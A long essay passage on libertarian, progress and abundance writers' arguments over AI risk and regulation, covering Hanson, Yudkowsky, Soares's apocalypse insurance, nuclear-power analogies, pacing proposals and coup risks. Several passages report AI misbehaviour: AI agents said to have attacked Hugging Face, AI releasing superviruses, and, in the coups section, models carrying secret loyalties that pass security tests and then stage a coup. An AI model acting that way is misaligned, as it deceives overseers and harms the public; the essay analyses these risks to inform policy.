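In the spring of 2023, Hanson argued in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that the fear of misaligned AI is mostly an old fear of the future, now applied to AI. Human cultures can take almost any shape, he wrote, and for 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, two years would bring a century's worth of change, so even without AI, people would live to meet descendants who were more powerful than they were and had quite different values.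 Hanson asked whether it could matter so much if those descendants came from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting.

In August 2023, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson called future AIs "literally our descendants". He defined a person's genes as whatever in them shapes the behaviour of later generations, and he thinks most of this is now cultural in humans. He argued that developers give AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and markets, which the AIs will pass on to the AIs they build, so people who fight AI for being strange are fighting their own offspring. He compared such opposition to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber the people at home and kill them.

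Hanson makes his charge against his old acquaintances in the same essay. He was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, and the conversation now felt to him "quite different from how we used to talk about AI". He guessed that recent advances had made human-level AI seem real and had set off an instinctive fear of outsiders. He worries that if voters stop AI, they may stop later big changes too. Fifty years ago, he argues, the public saw a nuclear-powered future unusually vividly and in effect voted against it, and more recently it did the same with the genetic engineering of humans. He suspects that other technologies got through partly because nobody saw what was coming.

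The guess about instinct may describe the general public in 2023, but it fits Yudkowsky badly. He had turned against rapid AI development well before his 2008 debate with Hanson, when no AI was impressive enough to provoke an instinctive reaction.

Calling AIs descendants also assumes that they would inherit human values, which is the point in dispute. A paperclip maximiser would inherit neither friendship nor law, and alignment researchers are working on whether training can reliably give an AI such values. Hanson adds that natural selection does not support favouring one's own generation, an argument with the same weakness as the accelerationists' appeal to the will of the universe. Readers of his spring essay made simpler objections. One noted that "all humans die" seemed an important difference between the two futures, and that Hanson had hardly mentioned it. Another said that he and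 his friends very much welcomed new technology, but that superhuman AI was more like an invasion by intelligent aliens.

Hanson is more persuasive about institutions. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he expected AI to develop under "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply competing AIs, test them constantly, and lose money when their AIs misbehave. He wrote that economists think people rarely rob and kill each other mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, rather than because they are kind, and he thinks such fear could restrain AIs as well. Where a failure would hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance, which is close to what some safety advocates ask for.

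Perry Metzger, a computer scientist who also posted to the Extropians' list, helped found the Alliance for the Future in 2024, which campaigned against AI regulation. Its director, Brian Chau, had called *Frontier AI Regulation* totalitarian the year before. Metzger's past connection to safety advocates, through the mailing list, was weaker than Hanson's, through a shared blog.

### Yudkowsky's defence of lawful force

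Yudkowsky admits that MIRI's draft treaty would involve force, the fact that most offends his old allies. The treaty would gather the expensive chips that companies use to train and run large AIs into a limited number of datacentres, under international supervision. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that it would be beneath his dignity "as a childhood reader of Heinlein and Orwell" to pretend that this involves no force. He recalls a passage about taxes by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, from which he concluded as a boy that government is violence. In it, the state fines you if you don't pay, jails you if you don't pay the fine, and shoots you if you try to escape from jail.

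He still thinks so, but he now distinguishes lawful force from the force bandits use. In a well-run state, people can learn the rules, predict when officials will use force, and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes does not get shot, an assurance that bandits don't offer. Lawful force also comes from a short list of sources (country, state, county, city), so even a fairly dim person can learn what each one forbids. Yudkowsky concedes that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it, and that the rules may be terribly unjust. A peasant may have to hand over two-thirds of the harvest and get little in return, but at least knows how to avoid the soldiers.

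Yudkowsky wrote so bluntly about airstrikes in his TIME essay because, in his view, a government can only avoid a threat that it understands. He cites a historical view that Hitler took Britain's polite warnings over Poland for weakness, and that Saddam Hussein similarly misread the Americans before invading Kuwait. He would have the United States and China tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified and will destroy an unmonitored datacentre with conventional weapons. He estimates that North Korea has around 50 nuclear bombs but doubts that it would use them in response.

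He uses the same reasoning against private violence. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not prevent 5 per cent of the deaths, he argues, because other companies would buy the chips and hire the researchers, and everyone would still die, only slightly later. Attacking one executive or building therefore does nothing for safety, and it turns the public against the people who want a treaty. He thinks only force that applies everywhere could work, and he looks to states to supply it.

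A commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules that the king was breaking, and many states today punish capriciously, for instance by letting prosecutors choose whom to charge. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states, which partly answers the objection. The objection still applies to a treaty, because a few great powers would decide which datacentres counted as rogue, and no higher authority could overrule a bad decision.

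The distinction works well against people who accuse Yudkowsky of inciting terrorism. It works much less well against the charge of statism. Libertarians have never denied that taxes are predictable; they object that the taxpayer didn't agree to them. To explain why governments may forbid this product in particular, Yudkowsky sorts products by the people they can kill:

- The customer. If a product endangers only people who knowingly buy it, the matter is by strong default between them and the company.
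- The bystander. Cigarette smoke harms people who happen to be near a smoker. Cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live.
- People on the other side of the world. They cannot move away from the danger, so governments have to negotiate.

Yudkowsky puts superintelligence in the last group. Most libertarian economists would recognise his rule as the theory of externalities, with the size of the authority matched to the reach of the harm. The rule is also a reason to oppose much AI regulation. A chatbot that gives bad investment advice endangers the customer, so a consistent follower of the rule would not regulate it.

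### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tried in 2023 to make the case without relying on a state. Many libertarians hold that a factory owner may not fill his neighbours' air with lead dust unless he pays for the damage. If he might do more damage than he could ever pay for, he should carry insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profits if his gamble succeeds while other people bear the losses if it fails, which Soares regards as an indirect form of theft. Soares says AI companies are gambling in this way with everybody's lives.

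Ordinary insurance cannot cover human extinction. An insurer would sell a policy against it for next to nothing, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares's version, which he calls "apocalypse insurance", therefore requires a company to compensate every person it endangers before it takes the risk, and to pay each of them enough to make the risk worth accepting. On the same principle, airlines might owe a very small sum to the people they fly over.

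Take a company whose next system has a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, and value each life at $1 million:

0.01 × 8 billion people × $1 million = $80 trillion

That is $10,000 for everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay put the stock-market value of the chip maker Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, at $4.5 trillion, so the bill would be about 18 times that. A million dollars is also a low value for a life, since American agencies use more than $10 million when they judge safety rules. Their figure would raise the bill above $800 trillion.

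Everything depends on the probability, as a few other values show:

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected loss at $1 million a life | Payment to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800 trillion | $100,000 |
| 1% | $80 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 trillion | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 10 million | $800 million | 10 cents |

At the top of the table the rule is a ban, and at the bottom it is a fee a large company would barely notice. Hanson and Soares could sign the same contract and expect very different results.

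Soares would let companies borrow against the good their AI will do. Suppose again that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, or 6 million a year. At $1 million each, that is worth $6 trillion a year, which would cover the $80 trillion in a little over 13 years. But if inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, the company's own share is $120 billion a year, and covering the $80 trillion would take more than 660 years. Soares also notes that a more careful rival might deliver the same benefits a little later, so perhaps the first company should borrow only against the difference it makes.

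Somebody also has to set the odds. Soares suggests large, real-money prediction markets. But a trader who bets on extinction can never collect, so the market price would probably be too low.

The harder problem is consent, because people in a real market can refuse to sell. If one person's refusal could stop a launch, one person could also ground every aeroplane. If an authority sets the price and overrules those who refuse, the trade is compulsory and the authority begins to look like a government. Soares would prefer a world in which everyone declined to trade with uninsured gamblers, but he doubts that such a system can exist on Earth. He therefore supports a state-enforced shutdown as a last resort, without much confidence that it will succeed. He spent years on technical research partly because he did not expect governments to solve the problem, and he turned to them when that research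 did not succeed.

Hanson proposes a less ambitious scheme of his own in *Foom Liability* ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself with explosive speed). He would make an AI's owner pay for any harm it caused, however careful the owner was, as courts already do with dynamite and pet tigers. He would add punitive damages, because some harms would go unpunished, and compulsory insurance for harms larger than the owner's wealth. A LessWrong writer, in a reply also called *Foom Liability*, first took this for a near-total ban on AGI but later decided it was a modest improvement on a pause. The writer wanted the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Even $100 billion is only one eight-hundredth of $80 trillion, but covering that much would give insurers a strong reason to inspect a laboratory before anything went wrong.

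Law professor Gabriel Weil explains the limits of liability in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He calls extinction "practically non-compensable", along with any disaster that leaves no working courts or that would bankrupt the company, since no plausible insurance policy would cover a million deaths. He proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, which only works if such accidents come first. Hanson expects AI to improve gradually, so for him liability is mostly sufficient. Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure may be the last, leaving no court to hear the case.

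### Whether the exception is libertarian

Soares thinks a libertarian can accept all this without making an exception to their principles. Whether that is true depends on the libertarian, because those who start from individual rights have argued about risk for half a century. The philosopher Robert Nozick held in 1974 that a community may forbid an activity that is too dangerous to allow even if victims are compensated afterwards, provided that it compensates the people it restricts, such as an epileptic whom it forbids to drive. The economist Murray Rothbard answered that force is justified only against someone who is attacking others or is plainly about to. He thought that if people may use force against an activity because it is risky, there is no limit to what they may forbid.

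A ban on superintelligence could be just under Nozick's standard, although the AI companies might be owed compensation. Under Rothbard's standard, a company training a model has attacked nobody, so a follower of Rothbard who supports the ban has abandoned Rothbard's principles, unless the company plainly intends to murder people.

Other libertarians care mainly about results, as Yudkowsky did in 2011 when he estimated that nine in ten bright policy ideas go wrong. Libertarians on LessWrong who support AI regulation use this kind of distrust to argue for it. They argue that rules usually slow an industry down, which is normally a reason to oppose them but a benefit if the industry is about to kill everyone. They don't expect officials to understand alignment, but they want regulation to give somebody else time to solve it. Zvi had reasoned in much the same way about the pause letter.

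Some arithmetic shows how much this depends on pessimism. Suppose one law in ten succeeds and lowers the risk of extinction, while the other nine backfire and raise it. A law is then worth passing if a success removes more than nine times the risk each failure adds.

| Risk of extinction without the law | Most that a success could remove | Most that each failure may add |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 points | 5 points, which is all that is left to lose |
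| 33% | 33 points | 3.7 points |
| 1% | 1 point | 0.1 points |

Someone in the first row already puts the risk so high that a failed law could add little to it. Even if every failure made extinction certain, the law would be worthwhile as long as a success cut the risk by more than 45 points. For Scott Alexander, in the second row, a law is worthwhile only if it does limited damage when it fails. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should reject any law whose failures would each add more than about a tenth of a point, and a law that handed the lead to a careless rival could easily do that. All three may distrust government equally. Counting lost liberty and delayed medicine would make a law harder to justify for each of them.

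Libertarians who judge by results therefore make the exception because of their estimate of the risk, since their principle requires only that the odds be good. Alexander has offered a reason why the estimate need not be as high as Yudkowsky's. He compares new technology to gambling with favourable odds, where a gambler should keep playing but never stake everything he owns on one bet. A gambler who has a 75 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet, and stakes his whole fortune each time, will on average multiply it by 58 after ten rounds. But he also has a 94 per cent chance of being broke, because the average comes entirely from the rare runs in which he never loses. Humanity can carry on after a bad medicine or a failed reactor, but it might not be able to after losing a bet on superintelligence.

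The comparison explains how one person can consistently want more nuclear power and less AI. But it works only if there is a real chance of losing everything, which Hanson and Andreessen deny. The charge of betrayal also fits Alexander poorly, because he wrote a long critique of libertarianism years before the public fight over AI.

### Other candidates for a ban

Saying that AI is special isn't a good enough answer to Hanson's fear that voters would go on to stop "the next big one," because Yudkowsky's last category is broad enough to include other technologies. Burning coal warms the planet for people who never bought the electricity. Chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators thinned the ozone layer above everyone, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Libertarians who accept Yudkowsky's categories can still oppose a climate treaty, but they can't say that climate change is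 none of a government's business.

His sorting settles who should decide but not what they should decide, and Soares's approach is more useful for that second question. The owner of a coal plant can pay for each tonne of carbon and stay in business, so a price is enough. A price becomes a ban only when the harm is larger than anyone could pay for, which is true of very few technologies.

Engineered diseases may also call for an exception to libertarian principles. In the January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky cited his joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. According to Stellar Moments, he said that biotechnology would have to come under control as well. Under his law, the threshold would fall from 145 to 130 in 22 and a half years, and the share of people clever enough would rise from about one in 740 to about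 one in 44. Controls that began with a few large companies would then have to cover 17 times as many people as at the start of that period, most of whom would need a laboratory bench instead of a datacentre.

Sandberg argued that nuclear weapons need top-down control, whereas antivirus companies and well-meaning hackers keep computer viruses roughly in check without it. He placed AI somewhere in between. Others hoped for what Mindplex describes as a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against AI risks. Such defences require much less of the state, but they depend on people surviving the first attack.

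A worldwide ban has another drawback that a national ban lacks. When Germany closed its nuclear plants, France kept most of its own running, and anyone could compare the two countries. If every country stopped at the same time, nobody could show what people had lost because of the ban, so a mistaken ban would be harder to repeal.

### Who changed

Safety advocates usually answer the charge of betrayal by saying that they hold the same values but disagree about the facts. In *Liron Goes on Jubilee's Middle Ground to Debate AI Extinction!*, Shapira calls himself a "lifelong techno-optimist" and is uncomfortable taking the anti-technology side in a debate. He says he normally favours technology but makes an exception here because of the "one little consideration" that AI companies admit they are heading towards a superintelligence they don't know how to control. In January 2026, Yudkowsky similarly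 told More and the others that the two sides had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences".

Yudkowsky seems to be right about More. Both men want people to live for centuries and to be free, and they disagree about whether AI would bring this about or prevent it. His remark would not be true of Hanson, who can accept that AIs with unfamiliar values might one day run civilisation in humanity's place, as he accepts that his great-grandchildren may be strange to him. Many safety advocates would consider that a catastrophe even if the AIs were peaceful, and no forecast or experiment could settle this disagreement.

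People can support government limits on AI whatever their political past. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he calls for enforceable international limits on AI, with governments mainly responsible for enforcement, and suggests that the surest method would be to stop making advanced AI chips. He bases his case on the danger of AI, without drawing on libertarian writers such as Hayek or Heinlein.

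Yudkowsky has changed his political views as well as his forecasts. He already feared AI in 2011, when he was still a minarchist, so that fear alone does not explain why he later called for a treaty. Between then and 2023, AI advanced quickly while alignment research, by his and Soares's account, did not. Besides this change in the facts, he reports changing his mind about force itself, and he expects his "fellow old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians" to roll their eyes at that. He has also become a little fonder of politicians. When the sponsors of a national ban on new datacentres asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a clause to stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules. Yudkowsky was amazed, and wrote that some politicians are a lot more sensible than "angry libertarian literature"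 had led him to believe.

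## Progress and abundance writers on both sides

The progress and abundance movements want Americans to build far more of nearly everything, but their members disagree about whether that includes the most capable AI.

Progress studies is the study of why technology and living standards advance or stall. Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison proposed the name in 2019. The abundance movement is more practical and tries to remove barriers to building housing, energy and infrastructure. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* credits the journalist Derek Thompson with coining "abundance agenda" in 2022. He and the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein published the book *Abundance* in 2025.

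Neither the progress movement nor the abundance movement is libertarian as a whole. Breakthrough Journal's *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (2026), an insider's account, lists both deregulation and reforms to make government more capable among the ideas behind abundance. People who joined for those reforms would hardly mind being called statists.

Both movements blame excessive caution for much of the slowdown in growth since about 1970, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the "Great Downshift". In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen used the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen to argue that people see the risks of a new technology but not the inventions that caution prevented. People who accept this argument will see a proposal to restrict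 AI as another case of excessive caution, unless they think AI is a different kind of danger.

In 2026 the abundance movement faced two opposite complaints. The New Republic criticised it as too close to the AI industry, noting that Cheri Bustos, head of a new group aligned with the movement, had been a registered lobbyist for OpenAI and Oracle. That September, *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026) complained that the movement was sheltering people who fear AI. Both complaints have some basis, since Breakthrough Journal names the Abundance Institute and the Institute for Progress as products of the movement, and the two organisations now give quite different advice about AI.

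### What happened to nuclear power

The usual example of excessive caution is nuclear power. Pethokoukis told Andreessen that some of the people who oppose it are now asking for a pause in AI, and the Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* made the same comparison. Andreessen said if he knows someone's opinion of nuclear power, he basically knows all their other political views. Noah Smith is an exception, because he counts the campaign against nuclear power among the worst "decel" movements but now thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth.

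Andreessen blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he says approved no new plant for 40 years. The actual gap in authorising new reactor construction was about 34 years, from 1978 to 2012. For most of that time no utility applied to build one, so a complete explanation has to cover why utilities stopped applying.

Regulation was one reason. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the commission ordered changes to plants already under construction, and builders had to tear out finished work and redo it. In a 2020 study of American construction costs in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed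 only part of that increase to safety rules. The effects of regulation and soft factors are hard to separate, because stricter rules also require more supervision.

High interest rates around 1980 made regulatory delays much more expensive. Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of construction, spread evenly over the years, and the utility borrows at 10 per cent. If the work takes six years, the utility owes about $1.3 billion on opening day. If it takes twelve, the utility owes about $1.8 billion for the same concrete and steel.

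Utilities also needed fewer plants. American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double it every ten years, but growth fell to between 2 and 3 per cent after the oil crisis of 1973. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island.

South Korea also licensed its reactors, but it built similar designs repeatedly, and the cost fell, according to its utility's own figures. Progress writers are right that regulation helped to stop American nuclear construction, especially when officials changed the rules halfway through a project, but they have less reason to think that licensing alone would have stopped it.

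Andreessen stretches the example furthest when he cites the millions of people who die each year from burning wood and other biomass at home. American reactor rules had little to do with those deaths, which mostly occur in poor countries where a coal or gas plant could also have supplied the electricity.

### Where AI differs

AI companies are in a much better position than the utilities of the 1970s. Demand for their product is growing quickly, and investors are eager to pay for more datacentres, so a rule that added a few per cent to costs would probably not stop construction. But time matters more to them, because a model can fall behind its competitors in six months, while a reactor takes many years to build and then runs for decades.

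The dangers are also harder to compare. When regulators delayed a nuclear plant, utilities burned more coal, and coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity. In a 2023 Progress Forum discussion of Andreessen's manifesto, one member quoted the science writer Matt Ridley's complaint that the precautionary principle holds new technologies to a higher standard than the old ones they would replace. This is a strong argument for reactors and driverless cars, but superintelligence would not replace an older, more dangerous product. Its supporters have to weigh its danger against disease and ageing instead, and unlike reactors, it has no safety record.

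People who want AI quickly can also learn from Three Mile Island. The accident caused no confirmed deaths, but it frightened the public and made regulators far stricter. An AI company may help the industry more by preventing a similar accident than by defeating a bill.

### Writers who expect a repeat

The Abundance Institute calls the fear of AI a "technopanic", meaning public alarm out of proportion to what a technology does. Its paper *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* cites press coverage of AI art in 2022, New York City's decision to block ChatGPT in schools, and a reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. These are good examples of alarm, and some of it looks misplaced now. But people who worried about school essays made no claim about extinction, so their mistakes are poor evidence about that risk.

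Pethokoukis is more concerned with who will have to ask permission. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he wrote that the "AI safety establishment" was already printing the permission slips. In his September article, he attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. In *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (October 2026), he accused doomers of taking their script from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which is set long after humanity has outlawed thinking machines. He preferred Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, in which a society gets through its crises patiently.

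He also expects AI to change the economy more slowly than its developers do. In *AI anxiety* (2026), he recalled that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and noted that fewer than one in five American business establishments used AI. Cheaper coding does little for growth if energy or regulatory approval is the bottleneck. Spending also tends to shift towards health care, teaching and other work that depends on human time. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), he made a similar objection to AI 2040, a scenario whose proposals include a joint slowdown by the United States and China. He thought readers should doubt the scenario's economics even if they accept its account of the technology.

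These bottlenecks probably delay the benefits of AI more than they delay some of the harms. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before AI can save many patients, but somebody using AI to design a virus does not need the rest of the economy to adapt.

Thierer points to China in Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), saying that if Americans get this wrong, "the Chinese are there waiting" with systems that have censorship and surveillance built in. In the same article, the writer Alex Epstein compares opponents of AI with opponents of fossil fuels, who in his view deny the benefits, exaggerate the hazards and ignore ways to overcome them.

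In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, draws a different lesson from the environmental movement. He thinks campaigners who began by opposing carbon emissions ended up opposing energy use and growth, and he fears that safety advocates will similarly come to treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. Yet he supports laws worldwide to stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight. He therefore disagrees with many safety advocates about where governments should draw the line.

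### Safety as a part of progress

Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, sees safety as part of progress, along with wealth and health. On this view, a better brake contributes as much to the railway as a faster engine. Crawford calls his attitude "solutionism", which means admitting that a problem is real and then trying to solve it, and he applied it to AI in 2023. Solutionism doesn't commit him to any particular law, but it does imply that worrying about AI is not in itself an attack on technology.

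The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works to speed up innovation, has turned a similar idea into policy. At the end of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing, automated AI development. The following month, Fist and Khan set out the institute's answer in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. They fear that if AI does most of the research on its successors, new abilities will arrive faster than defences, particularly against engineered viruses. They also worry that a company could gain unusual power by keeping a much stronger model for itself than the public has.

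Under their version of pacing, analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and at what level. Once companies reached that level, the government would encourage them to move people and computing power into other work, such as spreading existing AI through the economy, improving safeguards and repairing insecure software. Fist and Khan think this might benefit the public more than having companies use AI mainly to build more AI. They are probably too hopeful about how easily resources would move, since an expert in training models can't easily switch to biology. They also reject a ban on datacentres, which would slow useful work as well as dangerous work.

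They want the government to prepare for a slowdown now but not to begin one until serious risks appear. Even planning for a slowdown is notable for an institute devoted to faster innovation.

Noah Smith takes the danger of AI more seriously than he did in 2023, when he dismissed the fear of extinction in *Don't be a decel*. Introducing Fist and Khan's essay in August 2026, he wrote that AI might kill most people within a decade or two by designing "superviruses". He thought it might not matter much whether a lonely individual, a cult or the AI itself released them. He still loves the technology, and he later attacked pacing.

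Klein and Thompson are harder to assign to a side. Their book begins with an imagined 2050 in which AI has shortened the working week, but its subject is how to build things, and optimism about AI's benefits is compatible with almost any view of its risks. Klein criticised Andreessen's manifesto in 2023. According to a Progress Forum member who quoted him, Klein read it more as a complaint that society had gone soft than as an argument about technology. None of this is evidence that either man changed his mind about AI in 2025 or 2026.

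The forum member who quoted Klein was a self-described techno-optimist who found the manifesto "distasteful and alienating" and feared that the cause would suffer if Andreessen defined it. Another, who agreed with most of it, thought the list of enemies read as if Andreessen were promoting his own investments. A third objected to the attack on the precautionary principle, because nobody can be sure that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are harmless. Others were delighted, and one compared Andreessen to Thomas Jefferson. The thread has only 17 comments, too few to show how common each view was, but it does show that some people who favor technology disliked the list.

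### Rao's accelerationist case for pacing

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), by the writer Venkatesh Rao, supports pacing on accelerationist grounds. It was published on 22 September, ten days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Rao summed up his thesis as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying that careful movements save time because hasty ones lead to mistakes that need fixing.

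Other writers describe how haste could slow AI down. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) is by a supporter of the July letter who expects enormous progress in a very short time and fears that society's already fragile institutions will not adapt. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) applies the writer Stewart Brand's idea of "pace layers". In a healthy society, fashion and commerce change quickly while law and culture change slowly, and the slow layers keep the fast ones stable. An industry that gets too far ahead of law and culture may lose the public's consent to continue.

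Some invented numbers make the slogan easier to test. Suppose that fast development advances 10 steps a year for eight years, but that there is a probability *p* of an accident or a political revolt that stops it for five of those years. On average, it advances 80 − 50*p* steps. Paced development advances only 8 steps a year, with a lower probability *q* of the same stoppage, and averages 64 − 40*q*. Pacing gets further if:

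*p* > 0.32 + 0.8*q*

Pacing would be faster in the long run if it prevented every stoppage and haste carried more than a 32 per cent chance of one. If pacing only reduced that chance to 20 per cent, the chance under haste would have to be more than 48 per cent. An accelerationist can therefore support pacing without giving extinction any special weight, but only if they expect a serious backlash and think pacing would prevent much of it.

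That expectation is open to doubt. Pethokoukis observed in August that Americans who oppose a local datacentre mostly object to the power, land and water it uses, and slower frontier research would not satisfy them. In September, however, the writer Jasmine Sun argued in *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun) that anger about datacentres had merged with fear of misaligned AI after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. If she is right, preventing such incidents would calm at least some of the opposition. In *Regulate AI now—or else?* (2026), Pethokoukis also resists the policy analyst Anton Leich's political argument that delay will only bring worse laws, and makes a case for staying calm.

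Another objection is that nobody can tell how fast frontier AI is advancing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who joined the *ModelTalk* discussion, made this point but still preferred pacing to a pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem to the test ban treaty of 1963, which allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Satellites can count missiles but cannot show whether the AI in a datacentre is training its successor or answering users' questions. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies would help, but only in countries that allow it.

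This raises Thierer's worry about China again. The same article describes a mathematical model of a race between two powers. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is restricted. Fist and Khan want to extend the American lead to give the United States more time. A reader replied that keeping the lead might require the research they want to slow.

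Smith's objection would apply even if everyone cooperated. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he considers the possibility that AI will improve itself so quickly that it becomes godlike almost at once. He estimates that if governments halved the speed of progress, they would delay this from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He doubts that anyone could stop progress completely, and thinks alignment researchers would be unable to keep up as soon as the explosion began.

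Halving the speed doubles the time left, so doing it earlier gains more time. Two to five years would also be enough for some of the precautions Smith himself wants, such as better security around biological laboratories. His argument is stronger against people who hope pacing will solve alignment than against those who want time to prepare for engineered viruses.

The *ModelTalk* discussion raised the question of how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. By the earlier calculation, if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, that delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.1 percentage points to break even. In *AI acceleration*, Pethokoukis had already taken the opposite view to Rao's, calling faster AI the solution to AI risk.

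### Forecasts and values

Zvi argues in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. This is true of much of the argument among progress writers. Pethokoukis's bottlenecks and Smith's fear of superviruses, for example, are both forecasts. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi adds that opponents of the July letter want AI to go "fast" but imagine something much slower than he does.

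Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued on Smith's blog in September 2026 that AI could automate only short pieces of AI research and that progress had not sped up. The following month, however, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics replied that Anthropic had withheld much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster.

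Other disagreements would remain even if everyone made the same forecast. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the view, common among effective altruists, that a risk to humanity's existence has extraordinary moral weight that other risks lack. Two people who agree on the size of the danger could still disagree about whether to wait if only one of them counts future generations. Pethokoukis also treats his opponents' dislike of disruption as a matter of values. Some supporters of a ban may dislike disruption, but Smith and the Institute for Progress are comfortable with it and fear something more specific.

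Fist and Khan hope that clear thresholds will let people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who believes AI will never automate most of its own research gives up little by agreeing to limits that would apply only if it did. A threshold is less useful when people disagree about who should enforce it. Zvi accepts that pacing means giving some group a way to steer part of the world's future, and that there are reasons to worry about that. He would look for the best way to do it, but many libertarians object mainly to any group having that power.

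## The case that AI safety measures protect liberty

Many AI safety advocates also object to a small group gaining that much power over the future. They think careless AI development is one of the likelier ways this could happen, so people who care about liberty have their own reasons to want safeguards. Different versions of this argument lead to different laws.

### Armies that cannot refuse

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also leak a plan, and workers can strike against it. If AI did the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

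Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three routes to power:

- A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him, so he has nobody left to persuade.
- The head of an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty to himself. Military robots could pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them. If AIs also train their successors, one compromised generation could pass the loyalty on to the next.
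- A few people in a company or government keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking. They use it to gain influence until they can seize the rest.

Copies of one AI model are a weaker check than people because the copies will probably all decide the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot needs 100 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent. With 100 copies of one model, the chance stays near 5 per cent. Real officers influence each other, which narrows the gap, but it would still be large. Using five separately developed models instead of one raises the chance to about 23 per cent.

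This is a good reason for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as the report proposes. Davidson and his co-authors also want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. Governments would adopt principles for their own use of AI and supervise the leading companies more closely.

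A libertarian could accept the whole analysis and still dislike that last proposal. The person best placed to stage a coup may already run the government, and with closer supervision he would learn more about the most powerful AI and gain more influence over its makers. Some of that supervision would have to go to legislators, courts or outside auditors whom he could not easily dismiss. These safeguards would also have to be in place before anyone was ready to attempt a coup, while most politicians still feared becoming victims of one.

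Alignment research could help a would-be dictator if it teaches AI to obey its owner, because he needs AI that reliably does what he wants. The coup argument therefore supports aligning AI with the law or with published limits, but not making it obey whoever controls it.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

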